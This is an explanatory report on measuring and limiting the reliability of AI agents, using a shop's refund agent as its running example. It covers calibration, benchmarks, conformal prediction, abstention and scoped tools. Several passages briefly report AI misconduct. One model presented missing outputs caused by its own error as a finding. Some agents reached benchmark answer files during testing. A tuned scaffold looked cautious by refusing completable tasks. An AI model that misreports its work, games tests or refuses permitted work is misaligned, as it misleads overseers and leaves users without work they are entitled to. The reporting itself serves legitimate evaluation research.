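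The 15 models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, attempted two sets of tasks. One was GAIA, with 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier work had found errors, such as wrong answers in the key, in 24 of its 50 original tasks, so the team used the other 26.

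Each agent faced several kinds of test:

- five runs of every task under identical conditions
- five paraphrases of every task, which GPT-4o wrote to keep the meaning the same
- runs with simulated technical faults, such as failed tool calls, at a rate of 20%
- runs with altered tool interfaces, such as different field names and data formats

After each task, the agents also rated their own confidence, and a language model checked the logs for rule violations.

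#### The consistency formula

If p is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task, its consistency on that task is:

- consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds on all five runs of a task scores 1, one that succeeds on four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds on three scores 0.04. The team then averages these scores over tasks. An earlier version of the formula had a statistical error that gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results. Several readers pointed this out, and Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's results, explains the correction.

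An agent that always fails also scores 1 for consistency. On the tracker's leaderboard, the least accurate agent solves 16.7% of tasks but has a consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the others, so the score has to be read together with accuracy. Using five runs also slightly overstates the consistency of unstable agents. On a task with an even chance of success, five runs can never split equally, and the average score is 0.2 instead of 0.

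#### What the study found

Consistency was modest for all models, at 0.55 to 0.87 on the leaderboard, and the newest models did not reliably improve it on both sets of tasks. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. The amount of compute they used also varied widely, especially on GAIA, which makes costs hard to predict.

Paraphrasing tasks reduced the agents' accuracy more than technical faults did. The robustness score is accuracy under the changed condition divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. Twelve of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 with simulated faults, but scores on paraphrased tasks ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. An agent at the bottom of that range loses about a quarter of its successes when the same requests are reworded. The shop's test requests should therefore use the wording of many real customers rather than one engineer's.

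Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, how well confidence scores separate successes from failures, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models got worse. On the leaderboard, the chance that an agent was more confident about a success than about a failure ranged from 54% to 75%, while guessing would give 50%. This limits how far the refund agent could use its confidence to decide when to act.

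#### Limits of the study

The team tested agents on only two sets of tasks, which cover little of what agents do. They used one scaffold for each set, and another might give different results. The language model that judged safety can make mistakes, and other researchers could reasonably choose different scores or weights. The team also switched off the models' randomness where possible, which may have made the models look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

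The 26 airline tasks are a small sample for judging any single model. Running each task five times makes 130 runs, but if most repeats agree, they give little more information than 26 single runs. An agent that passed all 26 tasks could still fail on about 11% of similar tasks. The study is designed to compare models under changed conditions, not to locate an edge, but its methods transfer well to a company's own tasks.

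The team audited its own test setup and found that some agents could open a file that contained the GAIA answers, and many went straight to a website that had copied them. Every task with an Excel spreadsheet failed because a piece of software was missing. A tester who saw only the scores might have concluded that spreadsheets were beyond the models' edge.

### Why public scores do not locate the edge

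*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested six recent models in November on tasks its staff really do. The models included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its index of benchmark results.

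A lead on a public benchmark also does not show whether a model is good enough for a particular job. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI results that put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. Because the test gives partial credit, the lead shows only that Astra met more of the requirements on those assignments.

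In an earlier round in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about the same background information as a new employee would, its own workspace and one attempt per task, with no human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

The 65% score is the share of quality criteria that the work met, not the share of tasks with usable results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) states that the company would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra planned and ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities.

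Epoch had removed one task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt. The company now partly automates that step. Epoch therefore found one task inside the edge and many outside it. The sample is small, and Epoch could not measure consistency because the models attempted each task only once. Most of the tasks require judgement about research and design, so the results do not predict how the same models would handle refunds.

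A single score can also hide opposite results in different fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but its 164 on the software version was behind Fable's 167.

The scaffold can change the ranking again. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports results from ShellBench, a test of everyday tasks involving emails, calendars and receipts. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in one scaffold and lost to it in another. One of Meta's models succeeded on 56% of attempts in the first scaffold and 38.1% in the second. A shop that connects a model to its own tools and instructions is using another scaffold, which has no public score.

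Public scores can still narrow the choice to two or three models worth testing. The shop should then be careful about letting a language model grade its tests. In the Remote Labor Index, which has agents do paid freelance projects, AI judges gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times as high as human evaluators did. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, one reason is that a judge has to open the files in professional software and inspect them, which current agents do poorly. A refund is easier to grade, because a program can compare the amount and destination with the correct ones.

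### Predicting success on tasks nobody has tested

No shop can test every combination of features, so researchers have looked for ways to predict an agent's success on a new task from what it has done on others. Many use item-response models, which come from the design of school examinations. These place the difficulty of a task, b, and the ability of an agent, θ, on the same scale. The chance of success depends on the gap between them:

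- success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

The number a sets how steeply success falls as tasks get harder. Suppose the refund agent has an ability of 3 and a is 2. An ordinary refund with a difficulty of 1 succeeds 98% of the time, and a gift-card refund with a difficulty of 3.2 succeeds 40% of the time. Success falls to the required 95% at a difficulty of about 1.5, which is the agent's edge on this scale. METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with difficulty measured as the logarithm of the time a human takes to do the task.

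Testers normally estimate a task's difficulty by seeing which agents solve it, but this method doesn't work for a task that no agent has tried. A single difficulty scale also works only if the same tasks are hard for all agents. That isn't true when abilities are jagged, since one model may be better than another at travel bookings but worse at insurance.

The ADeLe method, from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), deals with both problems by rating what a task demands. A language model follows written criteria to rate each task on 18 scales, including reasoning and specialist knowledge. Tests on rated tasks give each model an ability profile, and a separate program learns to predict success from the ratings, which are available before any agent attempts the task.

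Zhou and colleagues tried this on 15 language models and 63 types of task. Their predictions were better than those of programs that worked directly from the task's text. The advantage was greatest on task types and benchmarks the predictor had not seen, though predictions were still less accurate there than on familiar material. Most of the tests used questions that a model answers once, rather than agents that use tools over many steps.

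A company can also train its own predictor on whatever features its logs record. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka did something similar for their grid game, using nine features of the game to fit a separate statistical model to each agent's wins and losses. Different agents were sensitive to different features, so a predictor built for one agent may mislead when applied to another.

Any predictor can fail at an edge of its own. For example, one that reads only the customer's message would miss a split payment. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of a predictor, because one that predicted success for every request in the shop would be right 96.9% of the time and would never flag a failure. The shop could sensibly use predictions to decide which combinations to test next. Before letting the agent act on requests that a predictor labels safe, the shop would need to test a sample of them, as it would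 for any other kind of request.

### Trial runs and staged release

Tests in a copy of the shop can miss what real customers do. In a shadow run, the agent receives live requests and proposes a decision on each, but its actions have no effect, and a clerk handles the requests as usual. The shop then compares the agent's decisions with the clerk's. At 20 rare requests a day, the shop would see 60 in three days and 300 in about two weeks.

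The agent can agree with the clerk and still be wrong. If clerks make mistakes on 2% of requests, the agent may make some of the same mistakes, and some of its disagreements with clerks will be the clerks' errors. A shadow run also cannot show how a customer would have replied to the agent's question, so it tests the agent's decisions better than its conversations.

Staged release limits the damage while the shop collects evidence on complete cases. The agent might begin with a random 5% of ordinary requests, or 45 a day. If its true success rate were 80% instead of 99%, it would make nine mistakes a day, costing £540. If it handled all 900 ordinary requests, it would make 180 mistakes a day, costing £10,800. After a week at 5%, the shop would have 315 live cases, enough to decide whether to move to 25%. The shop should set the rule for stopping before the release begins, so that nobody is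 attached to the result when choosing it.

Once the agent is fully in use, someone has to keep checking a random sample of completed requests of each kind. Complaints are not enough, because a customer who is refunded too much may never report it. Pan and colleagues also warn that an organisation cannot calculate a failure rate from a count of incidents unless it also records how much work the system did. Ten wrong refunds are a 5% failure rate if the agent handled 200 requests, but 0.05% if it handled 20,000.

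A small sample can be enough to catch a large change. If the failure rate on fixed-discount bundles rose to 10%, a random check of 29 of these refunds would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take many hundreds of checks.

### Retesting when the system changes

A new model can succeed at requests the old one failed and still get worse at others. Epoch's chart task was beyond the edge for an older model but inside it for a newer one. In Princeton's tests on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. A higher average score therefore does not show that every task the old model handled is still safe to give the new one.

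The clearest way to compare the old and new versions is to give them the same tasks and look at the individual results. Suppose the old model passes 110 of 124 tests and the new one passes 112. The new model might have gained two tasks and lost none, or gained ten and lost eight. In the second case, eight kinds of order that the shop thought it could leave to the agent may now go wrong. Since results vary by chance, the shop should run both versions several times on each task. If six tasks changed and all six got worse, the chance of that happening by luck alone would be 1 in 64.

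Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change and retesting the parts it affects, because old evidence may not hold for a new configuration. A new refund tool would require testing every payment method, while a new greeting might need only a brief check. A change of model can affect everything, so the shop would repeat the whole procedure. It would include the kinds of request that previously went to clerks, since the new model might be able to handle some of them, such as gift cards.

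AWS recommends running the tests automatically on every change that affects behaviour and blocking the release if the agent handles failures worse than before. Each failure in live use becomes a new test, and the team reviews the whole set every quarter. The tests are good for catching old mistakes that return, but the shop can't use them to estimate the agent's success rate because they consist of cases that once went wrong. For that, it also needs a fresh sample of recent requests each time. If the supplier allows it, the old model should stay in service until the new one has passed both the tests and a check on the fresh sample.

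## Whether an agent can recognise its own limits

Testing shows which kinds of request an agent handles reliably, but some requests fit no tested kind, and others look ordinary until the agent reads the payment record. If the agent could tell which requests it was likely to get wrong, it could pass those to a clerk and handle the rest itself. This requires a confidence score for each request and a rule for how high the score must be for the agent to proceed.

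### The threshold for acting

If p is the agent's chance of getting a request right, L the cost of an error and h the cost of handing the request to a person, the required success rate from earlier becomes a rule for single requests:

- act if p > 1 − h/L

An insurer that pays $5 for each handover and loses $200 on each error would set the threshold at 97.5%. In the shop, where a handover costs £3 and an error £60, the threshold is still 95%.

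The idea that a system should decline cases it may get wrong is older than language models. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow, who in 1970 worked out how a classifier should balance errors against rejected cases. *GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes two ways of declining, which a company can use together. In deferral, the surrounding software applies a threshold to the model's confidence. In abstention, the model itself answers "I don't know", a behaviour it has to learn in training.

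### Why calibration is not enough

Nobody knows the true p for a request, so the rule has to use the agent's confidence score. Suppose the refund agent reports 96.9% on every one of the shop's 1,000 daily requests and gets 969 of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but every score is above 95%, so the agent acts on every request and makes the same 31 mistakes as before. Because the scores are identical, the operator can't use them to identify which requests the agent is more likely to get wrong.

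Now suppose that the agent reports 99% confidence on ordinary requests, 90% on less usual ones and 30% on rare ones. It is still perfectly calibrated, and it now sends the 100 less usual and rare requests to clerks. Mistakes fall from 31 to 9, although the agent would have got 78 of those 100 requests right.

The two agents differ in discrimination. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The first agent's AUROC is 50% and the second's is 83%.

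Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. If requests that an agent scores at 60% confidence succeed 99% of the time, the operator can find this in its logs and correct the score. But relabelling cannot separate successes from failures when they all have the same score. Discrimination has also improved less consistently than calibration in the tests by Rabanser and colleagues.

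A score for each type of request adds nothing if the shop can already sort requests by type. It becomes useful when the difficulty appears only partway through a request, such as when the payment record turns out to include a gift card.

### Risk and coverage

Lowering the threshold lets the agent do more work but usually lets in more errors. Two figures describe the trade-off:

- coverage = requests the agent handles itself / all requests
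- risk = errors on those requests / requests the agent handles itself

For the agent that reports 99%, 90% and 30%, the shop has these choices:

| Lowest score at which the agent acts | Coverage | Errors a day | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 9 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 98% | 17 | 1.7% |
| 30% | 100% | 31 | 3.1% |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. An agent with the same score for every request has a flat line at 3.1%, because picking requests at random does not lower the error rate. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods by the area under this curve, where smaller is better. The area covers every possible threshold, but a shop uses only one, so it should compare agents at the risk it can accept.

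### Where a confidence score comes from

The easiest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for a number from 0 to 100. This adds only a few words of output and works with any model. However, the number is itself generated text, and it is usually too high.

Token probabilities are the chances the model assigned to the words it produced. They take almost no extra computation to obtain, but some suppliers do not reveal them. They also measure how predictable the wording was, so a wrong refund instruction can still have high token probabilities.

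*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared token probabilities with a check in which the model judged its own answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the small model Qwen-7B could answer 0.9% of questions at a risk of 10% using its average token probability, and 46.3% using the self-check. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the sum of the token probabilities worked better than the self-check. Developers therefore have to compare the scores on their own tasks.

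Agreement between repeated answers is a third source of evidence about an agent's limits. Eight runs cost about eight times as much as one, and an agent that moves money has to do them in a copy of the system. Agreement also doesn't reveal errors that the agent makes every time, as would happen if the refund agent sent all £40 of a split payment to the card on every run.

A developer with access to the model's internals can train a probe, a small program that predicts success from the model's activations (the numbers it computes while working). Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tried this on three open-weight models doing database, programming and command-line tasks. A probe that read the activations at each action had a discrimination of 65–84%, compared with 45–70% for token probabilities. The probe adds little computation during use, but training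 it requires past runs with known outcomes. Buyers of closed models cannot use this method. Mammen and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same kind of task, so the results don't show whether a probe still works on unfamiliar requests, where the shop most needs it.

### Detecting unfamiliar requests

Some detectors measure how far a request is from past traffic, without using the agent's answer. They convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare it with the embeddings of known cases. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a simple measure based on the angle between embeddings is highly effective. Another method compares the probabilities that two versions of a model give to the text. According to *Trust The Typical* (2026), this second method takes too much computation for most uses, while the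 distance method can become less accurate when further training for a task distorts the embeddings.

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) points out that it is hard to say what counts as unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the web. The shop can avoid this problem by comparing requests with its own logs instead of the model's training data.

Even then, a request's unfamiliarity is an unreliable sign of its difficulty. An agent may easily refund a newly launched toaster, though nothing like it appears in the logs, and still fail on three-for-two returns, even if those are common. A detector that reads only the customer's message would also miss the gift card. Real messages can be messier than test data. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025), one established detector did well on clean queries but was much less accurate on posts from the forum 4chan.

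### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns confidence scores into a list of possible answers with a guarantee. Suppose the refund agent gives a probability to each possible destination for the money: the card, the gift card or a split between them. The shop then takes four steps:

1. It collects 99 past requests with known correct destinations.
2. For each one, it calculates an oddness score, which is 1 minus the probability the agent gave to the correct destination.
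3. It sorts these scores from low to high and takes the 95th as a cutoff.
4. For each new request, it lists every destination whose oddness is no higher than the cutoff.

The list will contain the correct destination at least 95% of the time. In general, with n past cases and an allowed miss rate of α, the cutoff's position is:

- position = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

If the list has exactly one destination, the agent acts. Otherwise, a clerk decides.

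The 95% is an average over all requests. Rare requests are only 2% of the total, so the list could be wrong for every one of them without breaking the guarantee. The average also includes lists that go to a clerk. If half the lists contained a single destination and all the misses fell in that half, 10% of the automatic refunds would be wrong.

The guarantee also assumes that new cases are exchangeable with past ones, as if someone had shuffled them together and drawn the new ones at random. A January full of gift-card refunds breaks this assumption. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) calibrated ranges for a model's grades on one set of text summaries and applied them to another. Most of the ranges missed their 90% target.

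Calibration can fail when the conditions change, even if the question stays the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated models while they answered alone, then showed them other agents' answers. When those answers were unanimously wrong, the share of the models' answer lists that contained the right answer fell from 90% to 74%.

Giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones partly fixes this problem. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) did this by comparing prompt embeddings, and its lists included the right answer more reliably than standard lists when the subject changed. But reweighting cannot help the shop if none of its past cases involve gift cards.

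### Predicting success on multi-step tasks

Agents generally overestimate how likely they are to succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at telling easier tasks from harder ones.

In a second experiment, each model considered nine work contracts in turn, chosen so that it could complete about half. It earned $1 for each success, lost $1 for each failure, and could decline any contract. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective as it saw its failures, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made roughly zero profit. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, so the losses came from overestimating their chances of success.

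In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software repairs and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only four of the ten models were significantly better at the end than at the start at telling the repairs they would complete from those they would not. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Models that reasoned at length made no better estimates than the others.

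*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested estimates that a second agent running the same model made before, during and after 100 harder software tasks. The second agent could read the code but not run it.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted success, after the work | Discrimination, before | Discrimination, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 62% | 58% |
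| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 53% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 55% |

Seeing the finished work did not help agents judge whether they had succeeded. It may have made their judgments worse, though 100 tasks are too few to confirm this. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewing agent. Midway through a task, confidence usually fell, but by nearly the same amount in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Agreement between the models was also misleading. In 87% of cases, all three made the same prediction beforehand about whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

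Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs lowered overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points and raised the cost of each estimate from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the scores of good and bad solutions equally, so adjusting the original scores would have worked better and cost less. For the other two models, it lowered the scores of bad solutions more, but the improvement in separating good solutions from bad ones could be due to chance.

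Results were much better at the end of web research. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five open-weight models gave a confidence score at every step while answering hard questions. Their final scores had an average discrimination of 85% and usually discriminated better than agreement across eight runs. Halfway through, no signal's discrimination exceeded 60%, and average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of runs went on to succeed.

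Li, Yu and colleagues attribute the weak early scores to agents changing direction. On one set of questions, agents explicitly changed direction in 87% of runs, so a score given halfway often applied to a line of search that the agent later dropped. On command-line tasks, where earlier actions have lasting effects and agents change direction less, discrimination halfway through was 66–78%.

This result probably differs from the one for software repairs because the available evidence is different. An agent that has searched the web can see whether it found a page that confirms its answer, while a reviewer that cannot run the code can judge it only by how it looks.

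For web research, Li, Yu and colleagues recommend restarting the task when the final score is low. The refund agent cannot restart once it has sent the money, so a score would be most useful after it has read the payment record and the customer has confirmed, but before it issues the refund.

### Recognising an impossible request

Some requests have no correct answer, so an agent should abstain from answering them however capable it is. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions. Some rested on a false premise, and others left out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it. A language model judged whether each response abstained, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time on a sample.

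Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and the extra training reduced abstention even in mathematics. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite answer. An instruction describing when to abstain helped, without causing many needless refusals. These models date from 2025 or earlier.

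A newer model shows a similar gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, altered command-line tasks to make them impossible, for example by asking for eleven lost records when only five had ever existed. GPT-5.5, which had instructions for abandoning an impossible task, identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks (84.4%) but stopped properly and gave the right reason in only 26 (40.6%). For an agent like this, a better confidence score would solve only part of the problem, because the scaffold also has to ensure that the agent stops when it has doubts.

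Chen and colleagues then ran an automated search for better scaffolds, leaving the model unchanged. On the tasks used in the search, the rate of proper stops rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. With the same method, proper stops on new tasks in a simulated shop stayed at 25%, and success on possible tasks fell from 59.4% to 28.1%. A search that also rewarded completing possible tasks avoided that loss. An agent can look cautious by refusing more work, so a test of caution has to include requests that it should complete.

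### Asking for missing information

When a request is only incomplete, asking a question may take less effort than handing over the task. Models differ greatly in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for questioning the user and tested each on 100 office tasks with details removed. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The ideal rate is below 100%, because agents can complete some of the tasks without the missing details.

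Asking questions often helps, but not every model benefits. On software tasks in *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved 91% of tasks at least once in three attempts when it had the question tool, 22 points more than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% with or without the tool. Models that asked less often tended to gain more from each question, and *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that extra questions often stopped helping or made results worse.

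Whether clarification helps also depends on what the agent doesn't know. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification raises success by about 15 percentage points when the goal is unclear, but does little to stop agents from breaking rules. For example, the refund agent can ask a customer which of two kettles arrived cracked, but the customer cannot tell it how the shop's policy divides a refund between a card and a gift card.

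Instructions alone may not produce good clarifying questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about everything or asked questions too vague to be useful. They trained a small model with a reward based on how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer. A second reward taught it to ask only when the user's question was ambiguous. On three sets of questions, the small model outperformed the best competing method, which used a larger model.

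### How scoring affects honesty about uncertainty

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess because their training and tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding separate tests for false statements. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several widely cited benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

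A penalty changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer loses c points, answering has an expected score of p − c × (1 − p). This is better than the zero for "I don't know" when:

- p > c/(1 + c)

With a penalty of 19 points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 95% likely to be right. The same threshold suits the shop, which gains £3 from a correct refund and loses £57 overall, 19 times as much, from a wrong one.

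There is some evidence that rewarding correct answers discourages abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a family of open models at successive stages of training and found that the models abstained less after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. But penalties for failure don't help much if the model misjudges its chances of success. In the contract experiment, failure cost as much as success earned, and overconfident models still accepted too much work.

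Training can also target the estimate itself. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, to give a confidence score at each step of a task. One part of the reward compared that score with the final outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

- reward = 1 − (confidence − outcome)²

The average reward is highest when the score equals the true chance of success. If that chance is 30%, reporting 30% gives an average reward of 0.79, and reporting 90% gives 0.43.

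In a text-based game of household tasks, four versions of this training raised discrimination over the first three steps from 69% to 74–79%. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to 56–66%. The model completed about as many tasks as before.

Calibration improved far more, but Hathidara notes that much of this came from the model learning how rarely it succeeds overall. An agent that reports 96.9% on every refund has the same flaw. The model also got better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such training might help the shop's agent identify gift-card refunds as risky, but would not necessarily help it notice a mistake on an ordinary refund.

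## Restricting tasks and tools

Agents often misjudge their chances of success, so companies also set limits that do not depend on the agent's judgement. They can decide in advance which requests the agent receives, which steps it follows and what its tools can do. Makers of self-driving cars already work this way and have precise terms for it.

### Operating domains in automated driving

J3016 is the standard vocabulary for automated driving, published by the engineering body SAE International. It defines an "operational design domain", here shortened to operating domain, as the conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces this definition. The conditions can include weather, location, time of day and type of road.

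EVKX's *Operational Design Domain* explains that what must happen when a vehicle leaves its domain depends on its level of automation. At Level 2, the driver must resume full control. A Level 3 system can prompt a person to take over, but must reduce the risk itself if that person does not respond. A Level 4 system must reach a "minimal risk condition" without a driver, for example by stopping. The system also needs a margin to react before conditions become unsafe.

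SAE International (2016) treats driving and this fallback as separate functions in J3016, because a system that drives well inside its domain may be unable to handle leaving it. In its guidance, the University of York therefore asks developers to show that the vehicle is safe under the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Developers who cannot show this may have to narrow the conditions.

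### Knowledge limits

The US standards agency NIST has a similar principle for AI systems in general, which Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) call "knowledge limits" in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. A system should identify cases it was not designed or approved to handle, and cases where its answer would be unreliable. Their example is a program that names bird species. A photo of an apple is outside its domain, while a blurred photo of a bird is inside it, but the program's confidence is too low to answer.

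For an agent, the equivalent of the blurred bird is a task with a low confidence score, though such scores are often a poor guide. The equivalent of the apple is easier to handle if ordinary software can recognise it before the agent starts work.

A domain is easier to define for automated vehicles than for agents, because vehicles can measure speed and rain, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) standardises how developers describe a domain. Nobody can list everything a customer might write to a shop, so an agent's domain should rely as far as possible on records that a program can check.

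### A domain statement for the refund agent

Using the earlier test results, the shop could let the agent issue a refund only if all of these conditions hold:

- The customer asked within 30 days of delivery.
- The customer paid with one or two bank cards that are valid for at least another month.
- The return is a whole order or one item from a fixed-discount bundle.
- The refund is at most £200, and the order has had no earlier refund.
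- The customer has confirmed the amount and destination.

In every other case, the agent sends no money, tells the customer that a clerk will reply, and gives the clerk its findings. This is the agent's minimal risk condition. The extra month on the cards is a safety margin, because a card could expire before the refund arrives.

The shop should then look for requests that meet every condition but still should not lead to an automatic refund:

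| Request | Problem | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A refund for a cracked kettle that the shop has already replaced | The customer would get both a kettle and the money | Delivery records |
| Refunds for twelve £40 kettles, each on a separate order | The total is £480, well over the limit | The customer's order history |
| A refund for a kettle that gave the customer an electric shock | Other customers may be in danger | Only the message |
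| A refund for a kettle that was a present from the customer's sister | The money would go to the sister's card | Only the message |

Two extra conditions would solve the first two problems. Solving the other two problems requires a way to interpret the message, which can fail. For example, a search for the word "shock" would miss "it gave me a nasty jolt" and wrongly match "I was shocked by the price".

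The statement will also exclude some requests that the agent could handle. It should still exclude doubtful cases, because a wrong refund costs the shop much more than a handover.

Some requests leave the domain partway through. For example, a customer who is asked to confirm a refund may mention that they have closed the card account. The scaffold therefore has to check the conditions again just before the agent issues the refund, while it can still stop safely.

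### Routing requests

A router is software that sends each request to either the agent or a clerk. It prevents failures on kinds of work the agent has not passed in testing. The shop can build one from the conditions above and perhaps add a detector of unfamiliar requests as a check.

Routers also make mistakes. A perfect router would send the agent only the 900 ordinary requests and earn the shop £2,160 a day, an average of £2.40 per request. Suppose a real one wrongly sends 45 ordinary requests to clerks and 5 rare ones to the agent. The shop forgoes £108 on the ordinary requests and loses £195 on the rare ones, an average of £39 each. The daily gain falls to £1,857, and the 5 rare requests account for more of the drop than the 45 ordinary ones.

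### Fixed workflows and short runs

In a fixed workflow, programmers set the order of the steps and the model carries out only some of them. This prevents the agent from skipping a necessary step or taking unrelated ones, and leaves fewer steps for the model to get wrong. If ordinary code looks up the order, checks the date, reads the payment record and issues the refund, the model only has to ask for confirmation and write the final message. At 99% accuracy per step, the success rate rises from 94.1% (0.99⁶) to 98.0% (0.99²), provided the code makes no errors.

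A fixed workflow is less flexible than an agent's loop. As Reid and colleagues point out, the loop lets an agent try another strategy when one fails. Without it, programmers have to foresee each problem, such as a payment service that stops responding.

A step limit prevents an agent from repeating a failed action indefinitely or making a mistake worse while trying to fix it. An ordinary refund takes six steps, so the shop might hand over any request that takes more than ten. The limit does not protect against a single harmful step.

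### A general tool and a narrow one

Suppose the refund agent has a tool that runs any database command. The agent can use it to record a refund, but also to change prices, read other customers' addresses or delete every order. If the agent writes a command to mark one order as refunded but leaves out the condition that selects that order, the command marks every order as refunded.

A scoped tool could accept only an order number. Its code would check that the order belongs to the customer in the conversation, calculate the refund from the payment record, and reject any refund over £200 or a second refund on the same order. The agent could still pick the wrong one of this customer's orders, but it could refund at most £200 on that order.

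This tool also handles the split payment. Its code sends £25 to the card and £15 to the gift card, so the agent never chooses where the money goes. After testing the tool, the shop could add gift-card orders to the agent's domain without waiting for a better model.

Narrow tools can create a different problem if they leave the agent with no suitable action. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025), a study of 900 agent runs, describes a recurring failure in which agents replaced a missing item with a plausible alternative. An agent that cannot pass on a request may similarly use the closest tool it has, so it should have a tool for handing requests to a clerk.

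### Limiting the damage

Other restrictions accept that the agent will sometimes be wrong and reduce the harm.

Read-only access lets an agent look up data but not change it. It prevents deletions and wrong payments, but not the disclosure of private information.

A daily spending limit reduces losses from faults that other checks miss. If the shop issues about 900 refunds a day, averaging £40, it pays out about £36,000 and could stop automatic refunds at £45,000. If a faulty update made the refund tool pay £200 every time, the limit would stop it after 225 refunds. Without the limit, 900 refunds would cost £180,000. But the limit would not catch ten £40 refunds a day to the wrong card.

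Separating test and live systems prevents an experiment from damaging real data. The separation works only if the agent cannot find a password or access token for the live system while working on the test one.

Reversible actions give people time to undo a mistake. The shop could hold each refund for 24 hours so that a clerk can cancel it before the money leaves. The delay helps only if someone notices the error in time, and every customer waits a day longer.

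### What companies do in practice

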